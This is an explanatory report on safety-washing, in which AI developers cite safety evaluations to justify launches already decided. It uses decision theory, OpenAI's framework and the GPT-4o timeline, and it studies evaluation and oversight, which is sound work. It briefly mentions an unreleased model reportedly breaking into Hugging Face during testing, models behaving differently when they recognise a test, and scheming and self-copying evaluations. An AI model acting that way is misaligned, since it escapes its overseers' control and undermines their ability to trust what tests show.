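# Safety-washing: when safety evaluations justify AI launch decisions already taken

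## What safety-washing is and how a launch decision is made

Safety-washing means presenting a product as safer, or a decision as more driven by safety, than it is. In artificial intelligence, critics mostly direct this charge at the companies that build the largest general-purpose models. It often concerns their safety evaluations, which are tests and studies of what harm a model can cause and how well its safeguards work. A company can use even a sound evaluation to safety-wash a launch, as in the following hypothetical case.

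Suppose a developer plans to sell a new model from 14 May. In March it signs contracts with three large customers, and in April its chief executive announces the date to investors. The safety team receives the model on 2 May and spends nine days testing whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The team is competent, the tests are hard, and nobody pressures the testers. The model passes. On 14 May the company releases it along with forty pages of results, and newspapers accurately report that it launched after passing its safety tests. But if the model had failed, the chief executive would have released it on the same day with the same safeguards, adding only a paragraph about future work to the results, and nobody else in the company would have stopped him.

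The launch decision is the choice, normally made by executives, to release a model to customers or the public. In this story, it came in March or April. The commitment date is the day after which stopping or delaying the launch would have been costly enough to be unlikely. Here that was probably the day of the announcement to investors, weeks before the testers started work.

### Where the word comes from

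Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in 1986 to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment and saved on laundry. By 2018 critics of the technology industry were talking about "ethics-washing", a word that Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge that May. Wagner argued that companies and governments turned to ethics because it was softer than law, and wrote that it had become the new "industry self-regulation". He described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved, while declining any responsibility for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the 52 experts on the European Union's AI ethics panel, made a similar complaint about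 the panel's guidelines. Times Higher Education reported that he found them "strongly industry-dominated", but also the best of their kind in the world. Harcourt (2026), in *Expert Comment*, assumes that most people now know the term.

The term "safetywashing" reached the AI safety community through Adam Scholl's *Safetywashing*, a short 2022 post on the forum LessWrong. Scholl began with the example of the oil company Chevron, which keeps a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and, by his account, spends far more on advertising it than on maintaining it. He warned that the figures came from a book hostile to the company. He argued that as AI alignment attracted money and attention, more people would have reason to present their projects as friendlier to the field than they were. A second post, *Beware safety-washing*, followed on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. Scholl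 may not have been the first to use the word, since one commenter under his post recalled hearing it often among AI ethics researchers in 2018.

People now use the term "safety-washing" for at least three practices. Scholl used it for projects falsely presented as safety work. His example was a start-up that wanted to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". He guessed that the project would do harm, but admitted that he knew its plans only from its website.

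Others use the term for capability gains reported as safety gains. When a model improves at everything, its score on a supposed safety benchmark also rises, and the developer announces progress on safety. Ren and colleagues use the word this way in a study of benchmarks. *Safety Washing*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses it more broadly for any systematic overestimate of a model's safety by the usual tests.

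In the remaining sense of the term, which the invented launch illustrates, a company safety-washes when it uses an evaluation to justify a decision that the evaluation could not have changed. "Safety-washing" has this meaning in the rest of the report. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) makes a similar but distinct charge, that companies can use evaluations and other safety practices to influence what regulators pay attention to. A company could do this even with an evaluation that did decide a launch.

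### What separates it from fraud, weak tests and haste

One fair complaint about the term "safety-washing" is that it makes it easy to attack anyone whose idea of safety differs from one's own. Outsiders can measure a firm's carbon emissions, but there is no agreed measure of whether a laboratory is approaching safety the right way. The complaint is stronger when the term is applied to a research programme or a benchmark than when it is applied to a launch decision, because one can ask whether a failed test would have changed the launch without settling what good safety research looks like. That question has an answer, although it is often in a company's private email.

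Fraud requires a false statement or a concealed result. In the hypothetical launch, every published number is correct, and readers are misled only because they infer for themselves that the model launched because it passed. The people involved may not have meant any harm. The chief executive may have sincerely believed that the model was safe and that the tests would confirm it. Scholl made the same allowance for hotel signs, and was sure that some came from people who earnestly care.

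Honest but weak testing is common, and developers admit to it. OpenAI concedes in *How we measure alignment* that it relies on proxies because it cannot test a model in every situation it might meet, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A weak or rushed test can still be a real check on a launch if executives would have acted on a failure. Testers may not find much in nine days, but a company could also give them six months and then ignore their findings.

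In practice these faults occur together. Testers who start late have to hurry, which makes them less likely to produce an adverse result, meaning a finding that supports cancelling the launch, delaying it or adding more limits. If an evaluation cannot produce an adverse result, it cannot change the decision, even when executives are open to changing it.

### The usual path to a launch

Large developers set out their procedures in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on thresholds, tests and safeguards for their most capable models. The steps described here come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which assigns each role in writing; other developers may divide the work differently. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. One reason, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its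 safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), was that an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still sorts its tests by the framework's two levels, High and Critical.

The path to launch begins with the final model, the version the company means to ship. Developers save copies of a model, known as checkpoints, throughout training and keep adjusting the model afterwards, so a test of an early checkpoint may not describe the product. An evaluation's scope includes the version tested and the harms, conditions and uses covered. OpenAI's framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, and to updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in ability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model needs a safety review before it moves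 from research to use by the company's own staff, and another before it reaches customers.

Internal tests come next. Automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, measure rough stand-ins for a dangerous ability, and the company decides beforehand what score would raise concern. Where it wants more evidence, it runs "deep dives", such as attacks on the model by human experts or studies in a wet lab. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability. The framework calls for the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and it treats any single result as a lower bound on what a determined user could extract. The testers' findings go into a Capabilities Report, but however alarming the findings are, the testers have no power to stop the launch. At OpenAI, even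 who does the testing is disputed. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records that OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

External evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its tests. They too can only advise. In its framework, OpenAI promises outside testing of a model's capabilities where it judges that a launch warrants it and where such testing is "available and feasible", and it treats outside opinion as one part of the evidence. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, also leaves the choice to the company, which "may" seek outside input. Evaluators can publish their own detailed reports after what OpenAI describes as a confidentiality and accuracy review.

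A newer arrangement is the embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with continuing access to staff, models and records. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first four. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they receive checkpoints, source code and training data, and talk to the engineers responsible, depending on what each assessment needs.

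The company then compares the results with its thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which it says it will require stronger safeguards or stop. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. One way a model can reach the Critical threshold is by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI may not sell a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model needs such safeguards while still in development, and the 2025 text commits OpenAI to halting development until it has specified them.

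This is close to a decision rule, a statement made before testing of which results lead to which actions, but it leaves OpenAI considerable discretion. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. It may also relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says publicly that it is doing so, overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and OpenAI stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI writes that it has also used its judgment cautiously, treating models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out.

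A company can still release a model that crosses a threshold. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that both of its November models met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI released them with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. So after a bad test score, the argument is mostly about the safeguards, which the company describes in a second document, the Safeguards Report.

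Both reports go to an advisory group. OpenAI's is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. It can recommend the launch, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions, and it commits to keeping its proposals as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The company's leadership appoints the members and the chair, and can decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster". Under the framework, the group reviews every launch within the framework's scope, but OpenAI writes in its November 2026 post that determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The group's role may have shrunk since 2025, or the difference could be loose drafting.

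Executives decide whether to launch. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. This is the first step in the process at which someone can stop a launch outright. For example, OpenAI says it held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

The board of directors ranks above the executives and may reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee oversees major releases. When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, Jay Peters of The Verge reported that it had the authority to delay launches. But OpenAI's leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations, so the people who want to launch also describe the evidence, although the committee can demand further reports.

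The last step is publishing the system card, which some developers call a model card, where the developer reports the model's tests and safeguards. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of the testing, the results in each category and the reasoning behind the decision. The card appears when the model launches, too late to stop the launch, but it is most outsiders' main evidence of how the decision was made.

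### Five questions to ask about a launch

Someone who holds a system card and wants to know whether the tests behind it could have changed the launch has to reconstruct the steps that came before it. Five questions do most of the work:

1. Could a result have mattered? There must have been some possible finding on which the executives or the board would have stopped, delayed or limited the launch.
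2. When did the executives decide to launch, and what did the testers know by then?
3. What did the testers test? The model, the harms and the conditions should match what the company claims in public.
4. Who commissioned the work? It also matters who paid for it and who controlled its publication.
5. What happened to adverse results, including warnings from staff that never became part of a formal test?

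## Could any test result have changed the decision?

An evaluation informs a launch decision only if some possible result would have changed what the company did. The actual result does not settle this. When a model passes and the company launches it on the planned day, the test may still have informed the decision, because a failure might have stopped the launch. In the invented launch of 14 May, a failure would not have stopped it, so the pass played no part in the chief executive's decision.

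Someone judging a real launch therefore has to ask whether a different test result would have changed the decision. Decision theory makes this question precise and shows that even a competent, honest test has no value to the decision-maker if they would make the same choice whatever the result.

### What a test is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by choosing after seeing a result instead of before. In symbols:

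V = Σᵣ P(r) × maxₐ E[u(a) | r] − maxₐ E[u(a)]

Here r is a possible result, P(r) is its probability, a is an action such as launching or waiting, and u(a) is a score for how well that action turns out. E is the average over everything the decision-maker thinks might be true. The first half is the average score of the best action for each possible result, with likelier results counting more. The second half is the score of the best action without a test. The formula leaves out what the test costs to run.

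If the same action is best after every possible result, the two halves are equal and V is zero. The test is also worth nothing if executives will launch regardless of what the testers find, because then nobody uses the result to choose the best action. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove a version of this for AI agents already in use. In their model, a firm pays people to score an agent's work and then repairs the faults they find. If the firm cannot make repairs, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, no amount of scoring has any value, and the firm loses whatever it spends on it. Zhang and Esposito derive this from the model rather than estimating it from their data, which came from an agent that conducts job interviews. The argument also applies to launches, since it does not depend on what the action is.

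### One model, three ways to test it

Suppose a company thinks that its new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Launching scores 1 if the model is safe and −20 if it is dangerous, and not launching scores 0. Without a test, launching would score 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 on average, so the company should hold the model back. Launching is the better choice only when the chance of danger is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%.

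The company could run a full test, which catches 80% of dangerous models and passes 95% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. The test would pass 20 of the dangerous models and 855 of the safe ones, so the chance that a model is dangerous after passing is 20 in 875, or 2.3%, which is low enough to launch. Launching only the models that pass scores 855 − 20 × 20 = 455, or 0.455 per model. The company would have scored 0 without the test, so the test is worth 0.455 per model. A perfect test would be worth 0.9.

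A narrow test might pass the same share of safe models but catch only 20% of the dangerous ones, perhaps because it covers only one of several kinds of misuse. It would pass 80 dangerous models and 855 safe ones, so 8.6% of the models that pass would be dangerous. That is lower than the 10% before the test, but still too high to justify a launch. Launching is also wrong after a failure, so the test is worth nothing to the decision. A company that launches because of a pass makes a mistake even if every number it publishes is correct. With these payoffs, a test has to catch more than 57% of dangerous models before a pass can justify a launch.

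*Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes an inspection that could not detect the defects it was meant to find. The maker of the lithium batteries for Boeing's 787 scanned every battery for stray debris and wrinkles in the windings, and rejected fewer than one in a hundred. After two batteries failed in January 2013, one of them by catching fire, investigators found that the scanners' resolution was too low to show either defect. When they took apart batteries already in service, they found many defects.

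The company can also make the full test useless by rerunning it after each failure until the model passes. Every model then passes eventually, so the danger after a pass is 10%, the same as before the test. If the runs are independent, allowing two attempts raises the danger after a pass to 3.9%, and allowing three raises it to 5.1%, at which point launching is no longer worth the risk. Real reruns on one model would probably agree more often than independent runs would, so the test would lose its value more slowly. Retesting after engineers have repaired the model is different, because the new result applies to a changed model.

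| Test | Danger after a pass | Danger after a failure | Worth of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | 2.3% | 64% | 0.455 |
| Narrow test | 8.6% | 31% | 0 |
| Full test, repeated until the model passes | 10% | no model fails | 0 |

Before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, laboratory tests found the well's cement mixture unstable three times, and each time those responsible blamed the test rather than the cement. Rae and Alexander call this kind of repeated testing "double dipping".

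Outsiders usually see only the last attempt. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated what a developer gains by privately entering many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, and publishing only the best. With 20 versions, the top score rose by about 50 points, compared with an average score of 1,200. According to *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on such a platform before one release, and outsiders cannot apply a standard correction because they do not know how many versions a developer tried. Those rankings measure quality, not safety, but someone who reads that a model passed a safety test also does not know how many versions the developer tried.

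The worked example also assumes that the company bears the whole loss of 20. If strangers bore most of it and the company lost only 0.5, the company would still gain by launching after the model failed the full test, so the test would be worth nothing to its executives. The same test would still be worth 0.455 to a regulator who counted every loss and could block the launch.

### Choosing a test in order to persuade

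So far we have assumed that the developer wants to know the truth. A developer that mainly wants approval can choose tests that make approval more likely, and economists have worked out how much this can improve its chances.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both initially put the chance of guilt at 30%, and the judge convicts if her estimate reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report everything he finds. The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if the investigation reveals the whole truth.

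The prosecutor can do better by choosing an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. When the judge sees an incriminating result, which she knows the prosecutor has reported truthfully, she knows the chance of guilt is exactly 50%, and she convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to secure convictions.

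The judge gains nothing from the investigation. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the investigation, she correctly convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is again right about 70. The results change some of her verdicts but do not make her right more often. A test therefore has value only if some result would lead to a better action, not just a different one.

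The same arithmetic applies to the model with a 10% chance of being dangerous. Suppose that a regulator must approve the launch, counts gains and losses as in the table, and accepts a chance of danger of up to 1 in 21. Out of 200 such models, 180 are safe and 20 are dangerous. The test that wins the developer the most approvals passes all 180 safe models and 9 of the dangerous ones. A model that passes then has a 9 in 189 chance of being dangerous, which is exactly the regulator's limit, so she approves all 189. With a perfect test, she would have approved 180. Her gains and losses cancel out, leaving her no better off than if she had refused every launch. Yet this test would look respectable in a system card, because it never fails a safe model, it catches more than half of the dangerous ones, and the developer reports every result truthfully.

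Besides courtrooms, Kamenica and Gentzkow mention tobacco companies, which commission outside studies of smoking and can limit how precise those studies are. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) likewise applies the theory to producers who choose which tests to run and which statistics to report.

The model fits AI launches imperfectly, mainly because the judge knows how the prosecutor chose his investigation. Kamenica (2019), reviewing the later literature, writes that it deals with decision-makers who understand how the information was produced. A reader of a system card may not know which tests the developer considered and dropped, or how hard its testers tried. Such a reader can end up worse off than the judge, who loses nothing. If the regulator believes that a developer ran the full test when it ran the narrow one, she approves every model that passes and loses 0.745 per model on average,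 whereas she would have lost nothing by refusing them all.

Knowing how the test was designed matters more here than seeing all its results. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that letting the prosecutor hide findings doesn't change the outcome, as long as the judge knows which investigation he chose and can verify whatever he shows her. She can treat his silence as a sign that the findings hurt his case. Their clearest real example is the drug trial, whose design researchers must register before they enrol anyone.

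The prosecutor also needs to know exactly how much evidence will satisfy the judge. Robertson extends the example to a judge who especially dreads convicting the innocent, and finds that the result depends on the prosecutor knowing exactly how strong that dread is. An AI company rarely knows so exactly what would satisfy regulators or customers.

A more basic difference is that the judge decides the case, whereas at most AI companies the executives who choose the tests also decide whether to launch. They need to persuade a board that could overrule them, and customers, regulators and courts, who mostly act after the launch. The theory is more useful for explaining why a company would publish a particular set of tests than why it launched.

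### Tests that everyone expects to pass

Car makers crash-test a new car when they already expect it to pass. Most crash tests of finished cars probably change nothing about the launch, yet few people would call them a sham. If a predictable pass were enough to make a test safety-washing, the most careful AI developers would be the most open to the charge, because they have the best reasons to expect a pass.

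The objection is right about expectations. Suppose the company has good grounds for putting the chance of danger at 1% rather than 10%. Launching untested now scores 0.79 and is the right choice if no test is available. The model has a 94% chance of passing the full test, but a failure would raise the chance of danger to 14%, well above the limit of 4.8%, and the company ought to stop. The test is therefore worth about 0.11, even though nearly everyone who runs it will get the result they expected. The narrow test is still worth nothing, but for the opposite reason: a failure would raise the chance of danger only to 3.9%, so launching would still be right. Executives could reasonably ignore that failure, but they could not honestly cite a pass as grounds for launching.

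Rae and Alexander make a similar distinction. They count a check as a real attempt to learn even if everyone expected it to find nothing, as long as they expected this only because they believed there was nothing to find. They also warn that confident people misread results. On the Deepwater Horizon, the crew tested the cement seal by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe, and the pressure rose when it should have stayed down. Because the crew expected a good result, they attributed the rise to a previously unknown "bladder effect", ran a revised test on another pipe and accepted that result. Rae and Alexander chose four well-documented accidents and studied them in hindsight, so their study cannot show how often confident teams misread results when no disaster follows.

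A test can also be worth running for reasons unrelated to the launch. *From More to Better* (2026), which reports on a meeting of data scientists from several companies, gives the example of a test of one debugging task, which helps engineers find and fix a weakness in a coding agent. Such a test need not delay a release. The paper calls only for each evaluation to have a clear role in some decision, and it notes that a rare but damaging failure may be enough to block a launch even when average quality improves.

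Some testing has little to do with any decision. Martha Feldman and James March observed in 1981 that organisations systematically gather more information than they use and then ask for more, partly because gathering it has symbolic value. A blog post on their paper, at Eight to Late (2012), explains that having a lot of information is taken as a sign of the decision-maker's competence. Regulation adds another motive. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that documenting the reasons for deploying a model also signals compliance, and that European rules specifically require such reasons. A company may therefore run and publish a test that plays no part in its decision, out of habit or legal duty and without meaning to mislead anyone, but it safety-washes the launch if it then presents the test as a reason for launching.

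### Confirmation and cover

A test confirms a decision if the company expected to launch but would have changed its plans after a failure. It serves as cover if the company would have launched anyway and cites the pass as a reason. In both cases, the system card shows a pass followed by a launch. Telling them apart requires knowing whether, before the result came in, the company had a decision rule, a real fallback and enough time to use it.

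*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to work out which decisions depend on a test before they build it, since this affects every other choice they make. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report evaluations, asks authors to name the outcomes that would trigger specific actions, such as holding back the product, redesigning it or watching it more closely. If a company doesn't set such a rule in advance, it can decide afterwards that almost any score is acceptable.

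Critics say that developers often don't explain which test results would have changed their decision. One example is OpenAI's biology testing of its model o3. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of its High threshold for biology but had not reached it. On three of four tests, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts, and on the fourth it did so well that OpenAI said the test was nearing its ceiling. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* objects that OpenAI did not explain how it got from these scores to its conclusion, or which results would have changed its mind. A related post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argues that it should be easy for companies to say which results would change their minds. An outsider who knows only the scores cannot tell what results would have led OpenAI to conclude that o3 had reached the threshold.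 Still, o3 may really have fallen short, and the holistic judgment that OpenAI's framework allows may be sensible when tests are rough.

The fallback is what the company would do instead of launching as planned. It might delay, keep selling the old model, release the new one to fewer people or add safeguards. A company whose only alternative is to cancel will find reasons to doubt bad results, while a less drastic alternative can make even a weak test useful. Suppose the company could release a restricted version of the model with the 10% chance of danger, gaining 0.6 if the model is safe and losing 4 if it is not. Without any test, it would choose this option and score 0.14 on average. The narrow test, which had no value before, would now add about 0.05 to that average, because a failure raises the chance of danger to 31% and makes even the restricted release a bad idea.

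Anthropic made a choice of this kind when it activated its "AI Safety Level 3" precautions, a set of stricter safeguards. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* judged that existing tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, largely because the tests provided limited information. It still found Anthropic largely justified, since the results made the danger plausible. Evidence can justify extra safeguards without settling whether a model is dangerous.

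The company also needs time to use its fallback. Rae and Alexander found that organisations often carry out safety analysis after they have made the main decisions, when finding a problem would be very expensive or badly damage their reputation. People then work diligently, but to support what the organisation already believes. In an Australian government home insulation scheme in which four installers died, officials treated the start date of 1 July 2009 as non-negotiable, which gave them a reason not to raise problems that would require changes. The laboratory testing cement for the Deepwater Horizon's well finished its last test after the crew had used the cement.

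The later a company tests, the stronger the evidence of danger has to be before anyone will act on it, so a deadline matters less if the test is strong. Suppose that after the commitment date, calling off the launch of the model with the 10% chance of danger would mean a loss of 6 from broken contracts. If the model fails the narrow test, the expected loss from launching is about 5.5, so the executives launch anyway. If it fails the full test, the expected loss is about 12.4, and they still have reason to stop.

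## Finding out when the launch was decided

Companies rarely publish the date they decided to launch a model. But preparing a launch leaves dated records, such as customer contracts, press invitations, and venue bookings. An outsider can use these records to estimate when the company committed to the launch, and then check whether the safety test results came before that.

### How to estimate the commitment date

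The first step is to list every commitment with its date, roughly what the company would lose by breaking it, and whether it came with a condition. A company that has contracted to supply a model on 14 May, rather than once the model has passed its safety review, is not free to stop the launch without breaking the contract. Anyone can look for press releases, invitations, promises to investors and customers' own announcements, and a court or regulator may also obtain contracts, bookings and staff emails.

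The next step is to add up the costs of breaking the commitments, since the earliest one on the list may be trivial. Suppose a company faces the choice worked through in the last section, where launching after a failed narrow test loses about 5.5 on average and launching after a failed full test loses about 12.4. In March it signs contracts that would cost 3 to break, so a failure on either test would still be reason enough to stop. In April it promises investors a date, and breaking that promise would cost another 3. Stopping would then cost 6 in total, so only a failure on the full test would be reason enough to stop. If the company runs the narrow test, its commitment date is therefore the day of the April promise. If it runs the full test, the two commitments together are too small to bind it.

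It helps to repeat the estimate for each alternative to launching as planned. A two-week delay usually costs less than a cancellation, and a company can be committed to a date while still free to choose which version of the model to release.

The last step is to compare the commitment date with the day the results arrived and the time a repair would have needed. In the hypothetical launch of 14 May, the testers finished on about 11 May. If engineers needed three weeks to fix a fault and the testers needed another nine days to repeat their work, the company needed the results by 14 April to fix a fault and still launch on time. If the model had failed on 11 May, the company would have had to delay the launch or release a faulty model.

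Executives may decide to launch long before they tell anyone, so the decision can be earlier than any date on the list. But a company has to plan a launch before it knows the test results, and a plan it can easily drop doesn't commit it to launching.

### GPT-4o: a week of tests before a fixed date

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024. The main public account of how it tested the model is a Washington Post report, reprinted in the Sun Journal. The launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its then-new Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter, speaking anonymously for fear of retaliation, told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the framework's tests for catastrophic risks to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. The testers fitted the work into one week, despite complaints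 from employees. Before they began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party. One of the three said "We basically failed at the process," and objected that the company had planned the party without knowing whether the model was safe.

OpenAI disputed the conclusion but not the main facts. A representative of its preparedness team, also anonymous, told the Post that the tests did take only a week, but that this was enough time to complete them. He had seen in April that time would be tight and had spoken to the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team then rehearsed and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that they could start as soon as the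 model arrived. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect limited time to review the results.

The representative said his team had the full support of top executives and had not skimped on the tests. But he called the timing "squeezed" and said the team had told itself afterwards not to do it again. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had tested the model extensively inside and outside the company, but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said it had held back some audio and visual features to continue its safety work, and would allow more time in future.

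OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) supplies several more dates.

| When (2024) | What happened | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Outside testers start work on early checkpoints | OpenAI, in the system card |
| April | The preparedness team and executives agree on a fallback version | OpenAI's representative |
| A few weeks before launch | The team rehearses its tests | OpenAI's representative |
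| Before the tests begin | OpenAI invites staff to a launch party | Washington Post |
| One week before launch, exact dates unknown | The team tests for catastrophic risks | Washington Post and OpenAI's representative |
| 13 May | OpenAI launches GPT-4o with text output only | OpenAI |
| After 13 May | METR and Apollo Research, two external evaluators, test the model | OpenAI, in the system card |
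| Late June | Four phases of outside testing end, though outsiders are still testing the version for software developers when OpenAI writes the card | OpenAI, in the system card |
| 8 August | OpenAI publishes the system card | OpenAI |

The party is the most quoted detail, but it is probably the weakest evidence that the launch had already been decided. It would have been easy to cancel, and staff could have celebrated the earlier version instead. The invitation shows that OpenAI expected the model to pass, but so did many of the employees who objected to the rush.

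The April agreement is more informative. If the representative described it accurately, executives were already planning to launch a different version on the same date if a test failed. They had apparently set the date before the team had the final model to test, though nobody has published the contracts or other commitments that would show how much a delay would have cost.

The same agreement is also OpenAI's best defence. If executives would have released the earlier version after a bad result, the tests could have changed which version launched, though not the launch date. OpenAI would not have had to fix the newer version first, and the team had already tested the earlier one. OpenAI's framework at the time also included a written rule that it could release a model only if the model's risk, with safeguards in place, was rated "medium" or lower.

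However, the only source for the fallback is an anonymous representative with a reason to defend the process, and OpenAI never had to use the fallback. The company reported that the model was well below the limit in most categories. It solved 19% of hacking puzzles set at high-school level, none at university level and 1% at professional level. In 100 attempts at tasks a model would need to complete to copy itself and survive on its own, it never succeeded from start to finish. Its highest rating was a borderline "medium" for persuasion, because articles and chatbots it produced beat human writing in 3 of 12 comparisons, though not overall. A result near the limit would have been a harder test of the process, because the advisory group would have had to weigh it in very little time.

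The public record shows that OpenAI's leaders set the launch date before the final tests, that those tests took a week, and that the advisory group was short of time. It does not show that executives would have ignored a failure. To settle that, it would help to know how many days passed between the last result and the launch, which results would have counted as alarming, and whether anyone asked for a delay and was refused.

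### A report published 87 days later

OpenAI published the system card, its account of the model's tests, 87 days after the 13 May launch. The card combined evidence from before the launch with evidence that executives could not have had when the model launched.

OpenAI says that METR and Apollo Research assessed the model after the text version was public. METR ran it on 77 tasks in software, machine learning and other fields. Apollo concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, meaning covertly working against its developers with disastrous results. Neither assessment could have informed the decision to release the text version, though both may be sound and either could have led OpenAI to withdraw or restrict the model later.

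Other results are harder to date. OpenAI writes that it tested for catastrophic risks throughout development, "including a final sweep before model launch", but gives no dates. One study in the card measured how far the model's voice could shift people's political opinions. It surveyed more than 3,800 people and questioned participants again a week later, so it can hardly have fitted into the same week as the other tests. It may have come earlier, or after the text launch, since the voice feature was not yet on sale then. Anyone using a late system card to judge a launch should sort its results into those from before the commitment date, between that date and the launch, and after the launch. Only the first group could easily have changed the decision, and readers cannot safely assume that undated results belong to it.

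The voice feature is a useful comparison because OpenAI did not release it in May. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reported that OpenAI had delayed it until the autumn because safety tests were still under way. In rare cases during testing, the model unexpectedly imitated the user's voice. In one recording, it shouts "No!" then continues in a voice much like the tester's. OpenAI trained the model to use only approved voices and added a filter that cuts off the sound if the voice strays from them. It also raised the rate at which the model refused to identify people by their voices when it should, from 83% to 98%.

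These adverse results led to repairs before OpenAI released the voice feature widely. OpenAI does not say when its testers made each discovery, and it may have had other reasons for the delay. Still, its engineers had time to fix what the testers found. If the final text tests had uncovered a similar fault, OpenAI could have kept the May date only by using the fallback.

### A court dates a decision: *Metcalf v. Daley*

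In environmental cases, courts in the United States have considered for decades whether a study came too late to affect a decision. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects. An agency can begin with a short environmental assessment. If this shows that the effects will be significant, the agency must write a full environmental impact statement. Otherwise, it issues a "finding of no significant impact". NEPA does not apply to AI companies, but the agencies are in a similar position. An agency usually studies a project it already wants, and it may go ahead even if the study finds serious harm.

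The Ninth Circuit's *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), a ruling by a federal appeals court on the west coast, shows how judges can date a commitment. The Makah, a Native American tribe in Washington state, had hunted whales for some 1,500 years and stopped in the 1920s, when commercial whaling had almost wiped out the gray whale. After the government took the species off the endangered list in 1994, the tribe asked for help in obtaining a quota of up to five whales a year from the International Whaling Commission. The court reconstructed what followed from contracts, letters and an internal email:

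- In January 1996, an official told colleagues that the agencies had agreed to support the tribe.
- On 22 March 1996, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed a contract promising to propose a quota.
- In June 1997, a lawyer for two animal protection groups complained that nobody had studied the environmental effects. NOAA promised an assessment in July and published a draft in August.
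- On 13 October 1997, NOAA signed a second, similar contract with the tribe.
- On 17 October 1997, it published the final assessment, which found no significant impact. The whaling commission met the next day.

The judges asked when the government had made an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources", and by two votes to one they chose the day of the first contract, more than a year before the assessment. Their main reason was that if the assessment had found significant effects, NOAA might have had to break the contract. NOAA could have made its promise conditional on the assessment's outcome, but had not. The majority also noted that the assessment described support for the tribe as still undecided, although NOAA had made that decision in writing the year before.

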